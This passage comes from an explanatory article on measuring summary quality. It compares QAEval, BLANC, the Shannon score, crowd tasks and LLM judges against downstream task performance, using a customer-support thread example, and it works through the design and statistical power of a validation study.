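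If the reference omits message 31, QAEval won't include a question about the refund, even with a better model. The shop could instead write questions from its own ten points, which would avoid the need to mark replies. But a question about the card directs the answering model to that detail, whereas the second model has to pick it out without a prompt. A summary could therefore contain the answers to all ten questions and still lead to a bad reply.

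In Guo and colleagues' study of medical summaries, QAEval predicted comprehension about as well as the readers' own ratings did.

### Predicting the source from the summary

BLANC needs no questions or reference summary. In *Fill in the BLANC*, Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon (2020) hide some of the longer words in each sentence of the source and have BERT, a small language model, guess them. BERT guesses once with the summary in front of the sentence and once with a row of periods as long as the summary in its place.

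BLANC = accuracy with the summary − accuracy with the periods

If BERT guesses 45% of the hidden words with the summary and 35% with periods in its place, the BLANC score is 0.10. Typical scores are between 0 and 0.3. When a summary copies a sentence, BERT can find that sentence's hidden words in the summary, so Vasilyev and colleagues suggest skipping copied sentences. BLANC scores agreed with the average of ten annotators about as well as the weaker annotators' ratings did, but Vasilyev and colleagues warn that agreement with ratings does not fully validate the measure.

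The Shannon game is an older version of this idea. In 1998, Hovy and Lin had three people guess a document letter by letter. One saw the document, one saw only a summary, and one saw neither. The fewer guesses the second person needs, the more information the summary gives about the document. The person with no help sometimes took over three hours, so the game was too slow for regular use.

*Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon, 2022) replaced the people with GPT-2. I(D) is the document's total surprise, the sum of −log p over its words, where p is the probability the model gave each word. I(D|S) is the same sum when the model is given the summary first, and I(D|D) is the sum when it is given the document itself first.

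Shannon score = (I(D) − I(D|S)) / (I(D) − I(D|D))

In one example, a news story about a whale's record migration had a surprise of 580. That fell to 482 after a good summary, 540 after a garbled one and 52 after the story itself. A summary's score is the drop it produces divided by the drop the story produces, so the good summary scores 98/528, or 0.19, and the garbled one scores 40/528, or 0.08.

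Across the *SummEval* summarizers, the Shannon score's τ with experts' relevance ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.26 for BLANC. But the Shannon score's correlation with summary length was 0.43, about twice that of the experts' relevance ratings, so it is best used to compare summaries of similar length.

Both measures also give credit for predicting words that the task doesn't need. Mentioning descaling in a summary helps the model predict a whole digression, while mentioning the refund request helps it predict only one message out of 40. Like the mutual information measure described earlier, they estimate how much a summary reveals about its source overall, which may be useful when nobody knows yet what the summary is for.

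### Giving workers a task instead of asking their opinion

Crowd workers can also do a small task with the summary. In *GLIMPSE*, Darrin, Arous and colleagues (2024) summarized reviews of machine learning conference submissions by picking out what distinguished each review from the others of the same paper. They then showed people one summary and three reviews and asked which review the summary came from.

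People chose correctly 94% of the time with GLIMPSE's summaries and 85% of the time with those of Llama 7B, a small language model, although GLIMPSE's were about a seventeenth as long. The eight participants were graduate students, not crowd workers, and they made only 89 judgments across three methods, so the nine-point gap could easily be due to chance. GLIMPSE's summaries tended to be less fluent, so crowd workers might have rated them lower.

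A tracking number alone is enough to identify the espresso machine thread, so a summary that identifies its source may still not be useful. The shop could instead show workers only the summary and ask what the customer wants now: a refund, a replacement, a repair, or "can't tell". Workers would read 120 words instead of 40 messages, and anyone who knows the case could write the answer key, so this might well cost less than a careful informativeness rating.

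### Telling raters what the summary is for

A smaller change is to keep the rating but tell raters what task the summary is for. In the 2008 and 2009 TAC evaluations, which Deutsch and colleagues used to test QAEval, expert judges rated each summary from 1 to 5 on how well it responded to a stated information need.

These ratings agreed closely with a careful count of the facts each summary shared with human-written references. In 2008, the correlation was 0.90 across summarizers' average scores and 0.59 among summaries of the same topic. But nobody used the summaries in a later task, so the agreement doesn't show that either measure predicts task results. *UserSumBench* comes closer to testing this, because its raters used a checklist suited to the prediction task. It had no raters without the checklist, though, so it doesn't show how much knowing the task helps.

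### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that scores summaries in place of a person. Its instructions often don't mention a downstream task. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), for example, tells 17 models to act as "a careful evaluator of news summaries" and gives them the *SummEval* criteria.

Researchers usually validate model judges against human ratings, so the result depends on which humans they choose. Narayanan had a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters rate the *SummEval* summaries. Its scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd's. The average correlation with experts was 0.13 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.55 for this one, which is 64 times larger, while the correlation with the crowd stayed near zero. A judge that improves in this way produces ratings closer to experts', which helps the shop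 only if experts' ratings predict good replies.

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, found that predictions based on a few dozen features of an LLM judge's internal activity usually matched expert ratings better than the judge's stated score did. They did not test whether these predictions also match how well the summaries work in a later task.

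Agreement among several model judges can't replace such a test. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three models and three people rate legal reasoning that a language model wrote about human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, agreement (alpha) was 0.41 among the model judges and 0.09 among the people, but each model judge's ratings correlated with the people's average at only 0.16 to 0.33. The quality of the reasoning was almost unrelated to whether the model that wrote it had predicted the court's decision correctly.

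Judges predict downstream performance better when they know the exact task. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the model gpt-6-luna judged whether each sentence of a paragraph was needed to answer a given question. When only the sentences it rated most necessary were kept, about a quarter of the text, its accuracy on that question was 11.4 percentage points higher than after random deletion to the same length. In a similar test, a different model gained 10.4 points from gpt-6-luna's selections, so the benefit wasn't limited to the model that chose them. But on other questions about the same paragraphs, the selected sentences did no better than random ones.

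A judge that is given the task may still not identify which text helps a particular model. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defines a passage's usefulness to a model as the model's accuracy with the passage minus its accuracy without it. A passage can be useless to one model because that model already answers correctly without it, and to another because that model can't use it. Judges that were given the question could find generally useful passages but had trouble finding the ones that helped a given model. Models answered better with passages picked by a stronger model than with passages they had picked themselves. Running the downstream model on the text, as eRAG does, avoids this problem.

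*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that responses consistently improved when a judge picked the best of several. Having judges give finer-grained scores often improved the models trained on those scores, but did not consistently make the judgments more accurate. Evaluations of a judge should therefore check whether its choices lead to better replies, as well as whether its scores look right.

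Model judges often miss omissions, but a checklist can help because it turns each possible omission into a yes-or-no question. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) has GPT-5.4 judge whether a summary still contains a specific constraint, then uses a multiple-choice question to test whether the next model follows it. Together, the two tests could show whether the summary lost the constraint or the next model failed to follow it.

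### A validation study for the support threads

The shop could test all these measures on the same summaries to see which works. It would draw threads at random and have four summarizers each summarize every thread at about the same length. A supervisor would list the ten points for each reply before seeing any summary. The list should include restrictions that are easy to lose, such as a request not to phone the customer at work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports that agents' task scores hardly depended on how often a summary replaced their context, though about one of three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

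The second model, its prompt and its settings would stay fixed. The model would write at least two replies from each summary, and the supervisor would mark them without knowing which summary each came from. Score differences between replies from the same summary would show how noisy the scores are. More replies per summary would reduce that noise but take longer to mark. With the invented figures used earlier, if the model wrote four replies per summary instead of one, the shop would need 47 independent summaries instead of 75 to detect the correlation, but would have to mark 188 replies instead of 75.

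The model should also write replies from the full thread and from the customer's latest message alone. If it does badly with the full thread, the summary isn't the main problem. If it does well with only the latest message, the task barely tests the summary. The second problem occurred in *CompAct-Bench* when coding agents stopped a quarter of the way through their work. They then finished 64.0% of tasks with a summary and 66.7% without one, partly because their earlier changes were still in the code.

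The raters would be separate people who never see the replies or their scores. Half would know what the summaries are for. The shop would also calculate a question-based score, a BLANC score and a model judge's score for every summary.

The main analysis would compare summaries of the same thread by subtracting the thread's averages, as described earlier. The shop should also report how well each measure ranks the summarizers by their averages.

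Finally, the shop should set some threads aside and use them only to test the measure that did best on the rest. If it tried seven measures unrelated to performance or to each other on 194 independent summaries, the best would correlate with performance at about 0.1 on average by luck. Writing down predictions in advance also helps. Yao and colleagues made 51 predictions before running the relevant tests, and only 36 fully came true.

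### How many threads the study needs

A study's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant result when the correlation is real. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, Fisher's transformation gives the number of independent pairs of scores:

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r))²

n is about 194 for a correlation of 0.2 and 85 for 0.3. Here r is the correlation the shop would observe in its noisy measurements.

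Four summaries of the same thread don't give four independent pairs, because an easy thread tends to raise all four reply scores. Subtracting the thread's average from each score removes this effect but leaves only three independent comparisons, since the four differences must add up to zero.

| Correlation to detect | Independent pairs | Threads with four summaries each | Threads with two summaries each |
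|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 194 | 65 (260 summaries) | 193 (386 summaries) |
| 0.3 | 85 | 28 (112 summaries) | 84 (168 summaries) |
| 0.4 | 47 | 16 (64 summaries) | 46 (92 summaries) |

These numbers are minimums because they assume that ratings work equally well on every thread. If ratings work on password problems but not on refund disputes, the shop needs more threads to get a reliable average. It also needs additional threads for the final test. The shop should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole threads rather than single summaries, as *CompAct-Bench* does with tasks. Even with 200 tasks, its intervals for each model's success rate extend about six points in either direction.

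Four summarizers are enough to compare summaries of the same thread, but they give almost no evidence of whether ratings can rank the summarizers themselves, which requires comparing their averages. With eight summarizers, the shop would have 80% power to detect a correlation only if it were about 0.85 or higher. To detect a correlation of 0.7 with the same power, it would need 14.

### Reasons to keep ratings

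Sometimes the reader's experience is the goal. When people read a news digest over breakfast, there is no task to score, so a developer should ask them whether they find it clear and worth reading.

People also give low ratings to text that a model can use but a person can hardly read. Yao and colleagues tested LLMLingua-2, a program that shortens text by deleting individual words, mostly ones like "the" and "of". Given the remaining quarter of the text, gpt-6-luna correctly judged 80.8% of possible answers to later questions, compared with 68.3% when the researchers deleted whole sentences at random. The shortened text also worked slightly better than ordinary summaries of similar length written by two language models.

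In the espresso machine thread, the result might read "customer wants refund machine not replacement new card old expired". The second model might still reply well, but an employee would struggle to check hundreds of these. Automatic measures detect some of these readability problems. When Egan and colleagues shuffled the words in 100 summaries, the Shannon score was never higher for the shuffled version. But the wording that worsens GPT-2's predictions may differ from the wording that confuses people.

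A test built on one task may also poorly predict performance on another. *CompAct-Bench* ranked 12 models by how well agents could continue from each model's summaries. The rankings for web search and coding correlated at 0.62 (Spearman's ρ), but those for coding and office work correlated at only 0.26. Both figures are uncertain because they are based on only 12 models.

Yao and colleagues found a similar problem with summaries that two models wrote to answer one question. These summaries led to about 89% accuracy on that question but did no better than random deletion on other questions. Summaries that the same models wrote without knowing the questions beat random deletion by 7.6 and 10.9 points. If the shop chose summaries only by reply scores, the summaries might leave out the serial numbers it later needs to trace a faulty batch of machines.

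An informativeness rating at least covers the whole thread, but it may not predict results on tasks nobody has thought of yet. Pu and colleagues' results suggest that no single score can predict every task well. If the shop also expects to use its summaries to trace faults, it could add a few questions about serial numbers and purchase dates to its test.
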